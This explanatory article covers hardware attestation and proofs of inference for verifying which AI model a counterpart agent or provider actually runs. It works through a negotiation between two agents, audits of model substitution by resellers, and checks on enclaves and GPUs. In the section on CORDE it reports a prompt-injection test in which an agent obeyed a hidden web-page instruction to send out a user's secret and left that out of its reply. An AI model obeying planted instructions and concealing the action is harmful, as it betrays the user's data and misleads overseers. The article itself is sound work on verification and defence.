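# Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs for verifying which AI model acted

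## Why one agent needs evidence of which model another is running

Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of inference are two ways to establish which AI model produced an output when the model runs on somebody else's computer. Most customers, and many of the software agents that act for them, reach a model over a network. They send text and get back text and a model name, both supplied by the provider, the party that runs the model and makes claims about it. Nothing in the reply ties that name to the computation, so the provider can serve a different, smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it names, which is called model substitution. The party that checks the provider's evidence is the verifier, which can be a counterpart agent, a customer or an auditor.

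Suppose agent A, which buys supplies for a small firm, negotiates with agent B, which represents a seller. Over 4,096 tokens, they settle a price, a delivery date and a penalty for lateness. B says at the start that it runs Qwen2.5-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba has released for anyone to download. That may be true, but B may instead be running a smaller model from the same family or a model that its owner has trained to bargain hard. It may also have rented "Qwen2.5-32B" from a hosting company that delivers a different model. B's sentences would be fluent in every case, so A cannot identify the model from their fluency.

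### The basic concepts

A language model consists of a program and a large table of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32 billion weights, and it is an open-weight model because Alibaba publishes them. The program reads and writes tokens, which are fragments of text that average a little less than an English word, so the negotiation is roughly 3,000 words long. Producing those tokens is called inference. The program uses the text so far and the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one by a sampling rule, appends it to the text and repeats.

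Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. The weights of Qwen2.5-32B fill about 64 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each but only about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a much cheaper graphics processor. The rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities, and whether the result still counts as Qwen2.5-32B depends on how precisely B worded its claim.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string. Publishing the hash of a weight file is the simplest kind of weight commitment, because it ties the publisher to those exact weights. Agent A can download Qwen2.5-32B and compute its hash, but it cannot hash whatever model agent B has loaded on its own server.

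A digital signature, made with a secret key, lets anyone with the matching public key confirm who signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the message is true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving what a commercial AI service ran, dismisses signed receipts for this reason, since the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

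An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's operator. An attestation is a list of the software the enclave loaded, signed with a key in the chip. B may own or rent the hardware but, if the design is secure, cannot make it sign a false list.

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produces a given output from a given input, and it needs no special chip. B has to compute the proof, and agent A can usually check it with far less work than running the model would take. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, which matters little for Qwen's public weights but a great deal to a company whose weights are a trade secret. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, count both enclaves and such proofs as "trusted computers". Agent A wants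 either one to provide what they call computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input.

### Why B might run something else

The plainest reason is that a provider can save money by secretly substituting a model that takes less computation to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that bills for a large model but answers with a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing system, includes a test very close to B's case, in which a server replaces Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, cutting the arithmetic per token by more than half. Running the right weights at lower precision also saves money, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats serving a 4-bit model in place of a 16-bit one as the kind of same-weights cheating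 that matters for cost. Song's list also includes skipped layers, a truncated context and cached answers to similar earlier requests.

Some substitution has no dishonest purpose. Cai and colleagues point out that a busy provider may reroute requests to a variant with spare capacity. Faulty software can affect the customer in much the same way even when the weights are genuine. One engineer ran the real weights of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the open-source serving program vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, which are structured requests for outside software to act. Moonshot's own service produced nearly 1,300. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces most of the failures to prompt formatting that left out the marker for the start of the model's turn. Fixing the formatting raised the count more than fourfold.

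An owner may also lie about which model an agent runs for reasons other than saving money. Suppose the owner of agent A has tested Qwen2.5-32B, found it straightforward, and lets A concede more readily when it deals with that model. The owner of agent B then gains by claiming to run Qwen2.5-32B while running a model trained to mislead, even if that model costs more. Published audits mostly test for cheap substitutes, so they provide little evidence about this case.

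### What agent A stands to lose

The firm behind agent A may be paying for the named model, directly or through the seller's price. More often, its larger concern is whether past testing of that model applies to the one running. What the firm has learned about how Qwen2.5-32B handles pressure, planted instructions, or its own earlier promises applies to those weights and may not carry over to others.

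*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly such knowledge can transfer. It compared official services with "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models, often at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service, while models sold under the same name scored about 37% at all three resellers tested. One attack designed to extract harmful answers produced a harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official model and about 0.67 on the resold versions, so anyone who had tested only the resold versions would have thought the real model safer than it is.

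The remaining concern is responsibility. If B accepts the penalty clause and its owner later blames a faulty model, somebody has to establish which model wrote the acceptance. Alibaba, the hosting company and B's owner would each have a reason to blame one of the others, and a transcript alone would not prove which model it was.

### What audits have found

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports two incidents that illustrate the problem. In the first, some vendors' deployments of Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of how the model called tools. In the second, a bug in Anthropic's service for its Claude models prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks, while users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The bug was in the sampling step, so even a perfect check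 of the weights alone would not have detected it.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's own account of problems with its Kimi models, reports a widespread gap between third-party services and the official one, and attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot now publishes a test suite for vendors. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is reasonable for certifying a vendor but too slow to use during a negotiation.

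How often outright substitution happens depends on which services are tested. Zhang and colleagues ran a fingerprint test on 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service answers requests for one model), comparing their replies to a fixed set of queries with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In four of the eleven, however, the nearest match was a larger or newer relative of the claimed model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. The eleven failures are therefore better treated as unexplained behaviour than as cases of fraud.

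Open models on an established marketplace look much better. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosts, for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a bird". Ninety-two answered like the model they were listed as. Of the other four, one was probably the right model with its reasoning mode switched off, and two remain unresolved. The last sold Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers matched Gemma's, it identified itself as Gemma, and it billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which are the counts from Gemma's tokenizer; Llama's gives 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release. The endpoint disappeared from the listing within a week of Parikh's report.

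An older test that Parikh cites found that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints deviated from Meta's weights. That rate is much higher than Parikh's, partly because the older test detects any change in the distribution of answers, including honest changes of settings. When Parikh ran a comparison of that stricter kind, it flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints, most of which were still identified as the right model.

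Buyers of closed models can be less sure which model they are getting when they go through an intermediary. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that resell GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample was not random, the gap between the price groups is not significant by the conventional standard (p = 0.07), and a difference in answers does not show which model ran. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that quality also varies between hosts of the same open model, and that price is a weak guide to it. If agent B rents Qwen2.5-32B from an established host, it probably gets that model, but agent A has much less evidence of what B is running if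 B buys from an obscure reseller.

### Why testing from outside leaves doubt

All these audits test behaviour by comparing a service's answers with those of the real model. But honest services running the same model can also answer differently. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, lists undocumented choices that shift a model's answers, including the randomness of sampling, penalties for repetition and hidden default instructions. Even a single installation varies. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with sampling randomness turned off. A test that tolerates such variation also misses some substitutes. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* usually catches a provider that swaps one reply in ten, but under ordinary user settings it never caught one deployment of an earlier Qwen release at that swap rate. Wu and colleagues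 simulated a relay that answers a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test flagged it 4% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit models from the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. A provider can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A model can also pass a fingerprint test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed Zhang and colleagues' test at all three resellers they studied, even though its medical score collapsed at each one. Test results can become outdated within weeks. When Wu and colleagues repeated their measurements 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay–model pairs had gained or lost a flag.

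Behavioural tests need dozens or hundreds of answers, but agent A has only one conversation with B. A could slip in "Name a bird" between two offers, but B would easily spot the probe, and the answer wouldn't show which model wrote the penalty clause. Re-execution, or running the claimed model again on the same input, comes closer to testing the actual exchange, especially if both sides fix the random seed as Karvonen and colleagues propose. But it requires A, or someone A trusts, to hold the weights and the full input.

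### Three questions for any evidence

So agent A should ask what exactly B's evidence shows, whom the verifier must trust, and what burden it places on each side.

Verification methods differ in what they show, what agent A must trust, and what they require of each agent. An attestation shows what an enclave loaded, but not whether that enclave produced the sentence in which B accepted the penalty. It also moves trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues note, whereas a proof of inference requires agent A to trust mathematics and the software that checks the proof. Depending on the method, B may need special chips or extra computation, and its responses may be delayed. Agent A may only need to check a signature, or it may need to keep 64 gigabytes of weights available.

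A behavioural test gives A a baseline. It shows that a sample of replies resembled those of the named model, and it relies on B to treat test questions like any others. It is also cheap. Parikh's audit cost $7.20 and required the providers only to answer questions. An attestation or a proof has to show more and rest on safer assumptions, by enough to justify its cost.

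## Deciding exactly what has to be proved

If agent B tells agent A "I run Qwen2.5-32B", the claim is too vague for an attestation or a proof to settle. Alibaba publishes two sets of weights under that name, a base model and an Instruct version trained to follow requests. B could load either one at several precisions, add instructions before the conversation without showing them to A, and choose among many possible replies. Before asking for evidence, A has to replace the name with a statement that is true or false of one particular reply.

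Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which describes a system for proving what an open-weight model wrote, uses an equation for this:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the reply, W is the weights fixed by a commitment, x is the whole input, r is the randomness used in sampling, and F is the exact computation that turns W, x and r into y. F covers the whole token-by-token process, including the sampling rule, which uses r, and the stopping rule. Karvonen and colleagues check outputs by re-execution and need nearly the same information: architecture and weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed.

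In a negotiation, each of B's messages needs its own equation. For B's fifth message, the output y is the message itself, and the input x includes B's first four messages and everything A wrote in between.

### What B could change

A commitment to W rules out model substitution only if A gets the committed value from a source other than B. If B supplies the value, B can commit to any model and then truthfully prove that this model wrote every reply. In Solberg's scheme, a registry publishes the commitment when the model is released.

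Fixing W doesn't fix F, because B decides what its software does with the weights. B could skip layers, drop the oldest part of the conversation, or round the weights to 4 bits while loading them, all without changing the hash of the file on disk. The hashes in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme for proving parts of a model's computation, cover only the main weight matrices and some scaling factors. A registry would also have to fix the normalization parameters, the interpretation of the model's structure, the tokenizer revision, the decoding policy and the version of the serving software. Solberg handles part of this with a second published hash, which covers every constant outside the weights, including the lookup tables that stand in for functions such as the exponential. If a server could supply this hash itself, it could choose the tables and so change the function.

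B's owner can also leave W and F alone and change x by placing text before A's first message. An instruction such as "never volunteer a defect" could make a model that A's firm found straightforward behave differently, and the equation would still hold for the longer input. Solberg's verifier therefore converts the text to tokens itself and needs the complete sequence. It rejects a proof made with a hidden prefix because that proof is for a different x. Formatting is also part of x, so the missing marker that spoiled Kimi K2's tool calls was an error in the input, even though the weights were genuine.

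Full disclosure is awkward for B, whose instructions probably include the lowest price the seller will take. Song's design for closed commercial services lets a provider commit to its hidden prompts, templates and rules for inserting text, and then prove, without revealing them, that it used them to produce a reply. A would learn that B's instructions stayed the same throughout the negotiation, but not what they were. This protects A against a change of instructions partway through. It doesn't help if the instructions were dishonest from the start, unless somebody A trusts has read them.

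If B controls r, it can generate a thousand replies with Qwen2.5-32B and send the one that concedes least. Each reply is a genuine output of the model and satisfies the equation for some value of r. So r has to depend on something B did not choose. Solberg derives it from a number supplied by the client, together with the commitment, the prompt and the settings. B could still refuse to answer until it gets a convenient value of r, so A should count refusals.

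A shared seed also leaves B little room to depart from the model's own choices. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched when provider and verifier used the same seed, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidate tokens. Evidence that ignores sampling is much weaker because, as they point out, a provider could write any text, run the real model over it, and hand over a perfectly consistent record of the model's internal values.

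Greedy decoding avoids the problem because it always takes the most probable token and so needs no r. But it puts B at a disadvantage if the weights are public and A knows B's instructions, because A can then rehearse the negotiation on its own copy of the model and look for the offer at which B gives in.

The claim must also define where the reply ends. Suppose the model writes "We can deliver on 3 March if the port has reopened" and B sends only the first six words. The model did write those words, so a claim without a stopping rule would still be true. Under Solberg's definition, a reply must end with an agreed stop token or at an agreed maximum length.

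Not every proof system supports a claim this full. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype meant to show that a committed model produced each response. According to Solberg, who built a competing system, FlashProve does not check sampling, accepts a truncated reply as if it were a complete, shorter one, and by default proves only one greedily chosen token per proof. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test than greedy choice. If B offers "a proof of inference", A still has to find out which of these statements the proof supports.

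### Who has seen the weights

A commitment shows that the weights have stayed the same. Anything else A can conclude from it depends on who has been able to examine those weights.

With open weights, A can compute the commitment itself. Solberg's commitment is the top of a hash tree. A program hashes small blocks of the encoded weights, then hashes those hashes together until one value remains, so a later proof can refer to individual blocks. The commitment covers a version of the model converted to whole numbers, not Alibaba's original file, so A also needs the published conversion program. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the program takes under four minutes on one graphics processor, and two runs gave identical results. On different hardware, a rare rounding tie can be rounded the other way and change the commitment, so A should repeat the calculation on the reference hardware before accusing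 anyone. Once the values match, everything A's firm knows about the public model applies to the committed one, apart from whatever the conversion changed.

Suppose instead that B runs a company's private model, which an outside auditor tested last month. Tang (2026) argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the tested system is the one in use, or that the record of the test is complete. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that evaluators also cannot tell whether the model they tested is the one the company serves.

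A commitment can close this gap if the auditor prints it in the report and B's replies come with evidence that refers to the same value. If the auditor tests the model through the company's ordinary service and copies a commitment the company sends, the company may have committed to other weights. The auditor should compute the commitment from the files it tests, or demand proofs for the test answers as well. A then relies on the auditor's honesty and skill. Any further training changes the commitment, and somebody has to decide whether the old test results still apply.

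The company will also want a commitment that keeps its weights secret even after many proofs. Solberg's does not. Each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. FlashProve uses a hiding commitment. Pogorelec reports that making this commitment for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, takes about 39 minutes, and that it can then be used for roughly 16 million requests.

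If nobody outside the company has examined the weights, a valid proof shows that the same model answered each time, but not that the model is large, capable or safe. An attestation has the same limit when the list of loaded software contains the hash of a private weight file. B's owner could train a model to mislead buyers, publish a commitment to it and prove that it produced every reply.

Such evidence still has some use, because if the same commitment appears in fifty deals, A's firm can build a record of how that model behaves and whether it keeps to its terms. But the firm starts with no record, and B's owner can discard a bad record by publishing a new commitment.

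Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, found that a valid proof about private weights does not establish how much computation the provider used for the reply. A customer who pays more for a larger model therefore cannot rely on such a proof to confirm that they got one. The remedy is to tie the commitment to weights that are public or that a trusted auditor has examined, because the attack depends on the provider's freedom to choose what it commits to. Gong and colleagues place deployments with public or reference-bound weights outside the attack's scope.

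### Why the same model gives different answers

Even when A and B agree on the weights, the input and the sampling rule, ordinary inference is hard to write down as a single function F, because floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding happens at every step, so the order of additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded off, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits, and each token requires billions of additions.

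The test mentioned earlier, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The prompt was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and Qwen3-235B generated 1,000 tokens each time using greedy decoding. The most common output appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

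Thinking Machines found that outputs vary mainly because batch size varies. A batch is the group of customers' requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so somebody else's request can change the wording of B's penalty clause. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also identifies batch size as the source of variation when a model runs on a single graphics processor. A common explanation is that the processor's many parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time.

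Hardware adds to the variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. In one case, the probabilities of "know" and "have" as the next token were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Once one token changes, the model continues from different text. The standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was about nine percentage points for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on competition mathematics problems, but only 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller relative of B's model that does not write long chains of reasoning. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits nearly removed the differences.

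So if A runs Qwen2.5-32B on the same input and gets different words, B may still have been honest. A can deal with this in one of three ways when it defines F.

It can require B to use fixed hardware and software with kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical outputs with such kernels. In a speed test on a smaller model, they increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Checking is then simple because any difference counts against B, but the guarantee no longer holds if B changes its graphics processor or updates its software.

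It can define F in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Solberg does this, but the resulting model is slightly different. On a standard text collection, the integer version's most probable token matched the BF16 original's at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, and if positions were independent, the integer version would match all 20 tokens of a sentence from the original only about one time in twenty. B therefore has to serve the integer version from the start. *Seal, Then Sample* also warns that a proof of a later replay is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place.

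The claim to be proved can also allow a margin of error. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider commits to the full-precision model and to the scores behind each token it chose. For an audited reply, it then proves how far those scores are from the full-precision ones. B can keep its normal serving software, but A has to choose a margin wide enough to allow for legitimate rounding differences, and any cheating within that margin will pass.

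An attestation largely avoids the difficulty because it does not specify the exact result. All 80 outputs about Feynman would have been consistent with it.

### What A should fix before asking

For the negotiation with B, agent A could settle these points before the first offer:

| Point to fix | Agent A's choice for this deal |
|---|---|
| Weights (W) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A computes the commitment from Alibaba's download or takes it from an independent registry, never from B. |
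| Computation (F) | All 64 layers and the full conversation, with no 4-bit rounding. For an attestation: BF16 on a named version of the serving software. For a proof: the published integer version, with the hash of its constants. |
| Input (x) | Every token since the start, with a named tokenizer revision and chat template. B shows its instructions. If it must hide the seller's lowest price, it commits to the instructions before the first offer, and A needs a method that can handle hidden input. |
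| Randomness (r) | Greedy decoding, so none. If B insists on sampling, a stated temperature and a seed that depends on a number from A. |
| Reply (y) | The complete message, ending at the model's stop token or after 512 tokens. |
| Margin | None for a proof of the integer version. If A re-executes a BF16 reply, a margin measured beforehand on honest runs. |
| Messages covered | Every message in which B states or accepts a price, a delivery date or a penalty. |

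## Checking a hardware attestation step by step

Suppose agent B offers an attestation as evidence that it runs Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its server has an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. The H100 is a confidential GPU, a graphics processor that can join an enclave and attest to its own identity, firmware and mode. The enclave here is a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. The host (the server's owner and the software that manages the machine) can still start the enclave and shut it down.

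Agent A first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and asks for signed evidence that contains it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the basic checks. The signature must trace back to the processor's maker, the measurement must match a reference that A trusts, and the nonce must be the one A sent. Most of A's effort goes into checking the measurement, because A has to know the correct value.

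### What the processor signs

A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, taken before that software runs. The enclave's firmware, kernel and later components load one after another, and the machine adds each to a register R by the rule

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing, removing or reordering any component changes the final value. Intel's version of the technology, TDX, has one register for the enclave's initial contents and four more for what loads afterwards.

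*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) describes how TDX turns these values into evidence. The enclave requests a report from the TDX module, an Intel program that manages enclaves. The report contains the launch measurement, a measurement of the module itself and a free field that the enclave fills in, for instance with A's nonce. The processor adds a checksum that depends on a key inside the chip. The host then passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program in its own enclave, which verifies the checksum to detect any change by the host. If the report is intact, the quoting enclave signs it to produce the quote. On AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, the processor signs the report directly. In both cases, A follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer.

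### What the GPU signs

The CPU's quote does not cover the GPU, which does nearly all the arithmetic, so the GPU has to produce its own report. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting the data passing between an H100 and its driver.

When NVIDIA makes the chip, it burns a unique identity key into fuses that nobody can rewrite. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU then signs the attestation key's certificate with the identity key.

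The verifier receives five certificates, one each for the attestation key, the individual chip, NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the hardware model and NVIDIA's root authority. Each authority signs the certificate below its own. The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver supplies the rest. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It then checks every signature and checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

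If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report, which has 64 records, each with the hash of a component or setting. The report also lists the driver and GPU firmware versions, which the verifier uses to download NVIDIA's reference manifests. These are signed lists of acceptable hashes. The verifier compares every record with them and fails the GPU if any record doesn't match.

The attestation report must show that the GPU is in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. When Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register addresses from the host, almost 8% returned a value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 addresses did in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

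The host could also try to swap the GPU after the check. To prevent this, the driver inside the enclave and the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and use it to derive the keys that protect their traffic. A substitute GPU would not have those keys.

### Reference values and the release of keys

NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPUs, and Intel and AMD vouch for their processors. The image, the complete software package that B's enclave loads, is harder to check because B's side chose it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns approval of the measurements to the party that protects the model's intellectual property, and lists a malicious image from the model provider among the dangers that confidential computing does not cover. If A accepted B's list of approved values, an image built to deceive A could pass the check.

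A therefore needs an image that someone it trusts has read, and a build process that turns the same source code into the same bytes on any machine. A or its auditor can then rebuild the image, compute the expected measurement and compare it with the quote. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) suggest publishing the expected values, as Apple does for its Private Cloud Compute, in a transparency log, a public record that the publisher can add to but not secretly rewrite.

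Passing the check usually triggers the release of a key. In NVIDIA's reference design for companies that install secret models on a customer's machines, the weights arrive encrypted, and the software stack must pass attestation before the model can run. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, found a weakness in attesting the virtual machine as a whole. An administrator of Kubernetes, the software many clouds use to run programs, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine that launched correctly. Their system therefore hashes the AI application itself while it runs, gives decryption keys only to an application with the right hash, and disables the functions that could copy its memory.

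Qwen's weights are public, so A has no such key to withhold. Instead, A can withhold its first offer until every check has passed. The enclave generates an encryption key pair and puts the public key in the quote's free field, and A encrypts the offer to that key. This also protects A against a redirected connection.

### Linking the weights to the measurement

All these steps could succeed while B runs the wrong model. Launch measurements cover software, but a server commonly downloads its model weights after launch, as ordinary data files. The launch measurement would be identical whether the same operating system and copy of vLLM loaded Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or a model trained to mislead buyers.

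The remedy is to put the expected hash of the weights inside the software that the processor measures. CORDE, built by Shiina and colleagues, does this with a set-up close to B's. It serves Qwen3-32B at 16-bit precision through vLLM on one H100, inside an AMD enclave rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The container image (the packaged program and its files) includes the model's expected revision and a hash for each model file. At start-up, a loader in the image checks the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration against these hashes, and vLLM can load the model only if they match.

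In the negotiation, this lets A trace the signature all the way to the weights. AMD's certificates show that a genuine processor signed the quote. The quote contains a measurement, which A matches to an image it has rebuilt. Inside that image, A finds the loader and its list of digests. A hashes the weights it downloaded from Alibaba and gets the same digests. If the loader behaves as its source code specifies, B's server can only have started with those weights.

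File digests do not rule out rounding the weights to 4 bits at load time, but CORDE's attestation also covers the commands that start each container, so A can check those commands for an instruction to compress the model. Shiina and colleagues also make vLLM compute each reply the same way whatever the batch size. They do this for privacy, but it would also help A with re-execution.

In CORDE, software inside the enclave checks the GPU's report for users, and vLLM starts only if the GPU passes. Because the processor has measured that software, A can rely on the result without handling NVIDIA's certificates. But A learns only that the GPU passed at start-up. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate the next day, A would not find out from the processor's quote.

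Weight digests are a minor part of CORDE, whose main purpose is to control what leaves the enclave. Before an agent sends anything derived from a user's data to an outside service, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that runs in a separate enclave. In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction to send a user's secret to another address. The agent obeyed and did not mention this in its reply, but the log contained the request. Across 723 benchmark tasks, all 13,402 tool requests that the researchers observed from outside matched entries in the log.

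Such a log would help A detect a substitution that a weight digest misses. B's server could load the genuine Qwen model but forward A's messages to a different model elsewhere and return that model's answers as its own. A careful reading of the attested code should show whether this is possible. With CORDE, A could also check the log for forwarded messages, if A is the registered user whose data the system tracks.

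### Putting the model's hash in the quote

CORDE's image starts only with one permitted model, whereas the software in PAL\*M, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, can load any model but puts a hash of what it loads in the quote. For a single answer, the quote covers the GPU's evidence and hashes of the question, the weights, the tokenizer and the answer. For a conversation, it also covers a hash of the history. The quote would therefore cover the sentence in which B accepted the penalty, which a launch quote does not. PAL\*M's definitions do not list sampling settings, so A would still have to find those in the measured software.

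The two designs also produce different results if a dishonest B loads the wrong weights. Under CORDE, B's server would not start, so A would get no evidence. Under PAL\*M, A would receive a valid quote containing an unfamiliar hash, and would be deceived if it checked only the signature.

Hashing takes time because the software has to read every weight. Hashing Llama-3.1-8B, which fills 15 gigabytes, took about 27 seconds and raised the time for one answer from 15 seconds to 43. Over a session of 50 prompts, the overhead fell to 11% because the system hashed the model only once. At the same rate, hashing B's 64 gigabytes would take about two minutes at the start of the negotiation.

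PAL\*M can attest to test scores and model compression as well as answers. An evaluation quote ties a test score to hashes of the model and the test data, so A can match an auditor's score to the weights behind B's reply. Chantasantitam and colleagues tried this with three models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that producing the quote added between 1% and 2.5% to the running time when the test data fitted in memory. A quote can also link a compressed model to its original. If A were willing to accept a 4-bit model, B could use such a quote to show that its copy was made from Alibaba's weights by a named method.

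The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, and it confirmed the properties they specified. They assumed that the hardware is sound and excluded physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through things such as timing.

### What agent A has to check

A can do most of this work before it meets B. It can rebuild the image, read it, hash Alibaba's files and set minimum firmware versions. During the negotiation, its software only has to make the comparisons below.

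| Check | What A compares | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The nonce in the quote with the one A just sent | The signature is valid but the nonce is old or missing. B may be replaying a quote from a server it has since changed. |
| Certificate status | Each certificate with the one above it, up to A's own copy of the maker's root, and each with the maker's revocation list | The chain ends at an unknown root, or the maker lists a certificate as revoked. The signature itself may still verify. |
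| Firmware versions | The processor's patch level and the GPU's firmware and driver with A's minimum versions | The hardware is genuine, but a version is too old and may have known security holes. |
| Modes | Debug mode off on both processor and GPU, and the GPU's confidential mode on | All the hashes may match while one flag is wrong. With debug mode on, the operator may be able to inspect or alter the enclave. If the GPU's report is missing, B may be using an ordinary GPU. |
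| Software image | The launch measurement with the value from A's own rebuild, including start-up commands and a rule against administrator logins | Two hashes differ, with no indication of why. |
| Weight digest | The digests in the image, or the hash in a PAL\*M quote, with A's hashes of Alibaba's files | A finds an unfamiliar digest. If the image has the right digests but B supplied other files, the server does not start. |

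A mismatch in the software image is the hardest to interpret. *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, which covers an attested service from the Canadian AI company Cohere, says that any change to the image, the model or its configuration changes the measurements. A routine security update therefore looks the same to A as a hidden back door. A should refuse to continue until it has rebuilt the image from the new source code, even though B will often be innocent. An old nonce or an active debug mode is more suspicious, because B's operator can normally correct either without changing the software.

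### What an attestation cannot yet cover

Measurements describe software at the moment it loads. If an attacker later exploits a bug in vLLM, the register still holds the original value. NVIDIA says its technology does not protect against vulnerable inference code.

B's private instructions also fall outside the launch measurement if they arrive as ordinary input. Bicakci's design includes such instructions in the measurement. It is meant for a public agency that scores grant proposals with an AI model and wants to keep its scoring rules secret from applicants. The enclave measures the rules together with the model, so an auditor can confirm that the agency used the approved version while the rules stay secret from applicants. B could handle the seller's lowest price the same way if A and the seller agreed on an auditor.

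Models that need several GPUs raise a different difficulty, because the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its processors. On the H100 generation, the host can assign a group of connected GPUs to one enclave. Gu and colleagues report that the traffic between those GPUs is left unencrypted for speed, so the customer must trust that nobody has access to the connections.

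NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation lets several customers share one machine. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which the host can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the switches that connect the GPUs in each group. When two customers ran at once on separate pairs of GPUs, each customer's enclave could detect only its own two GPUs, and NVLink encryption worked.

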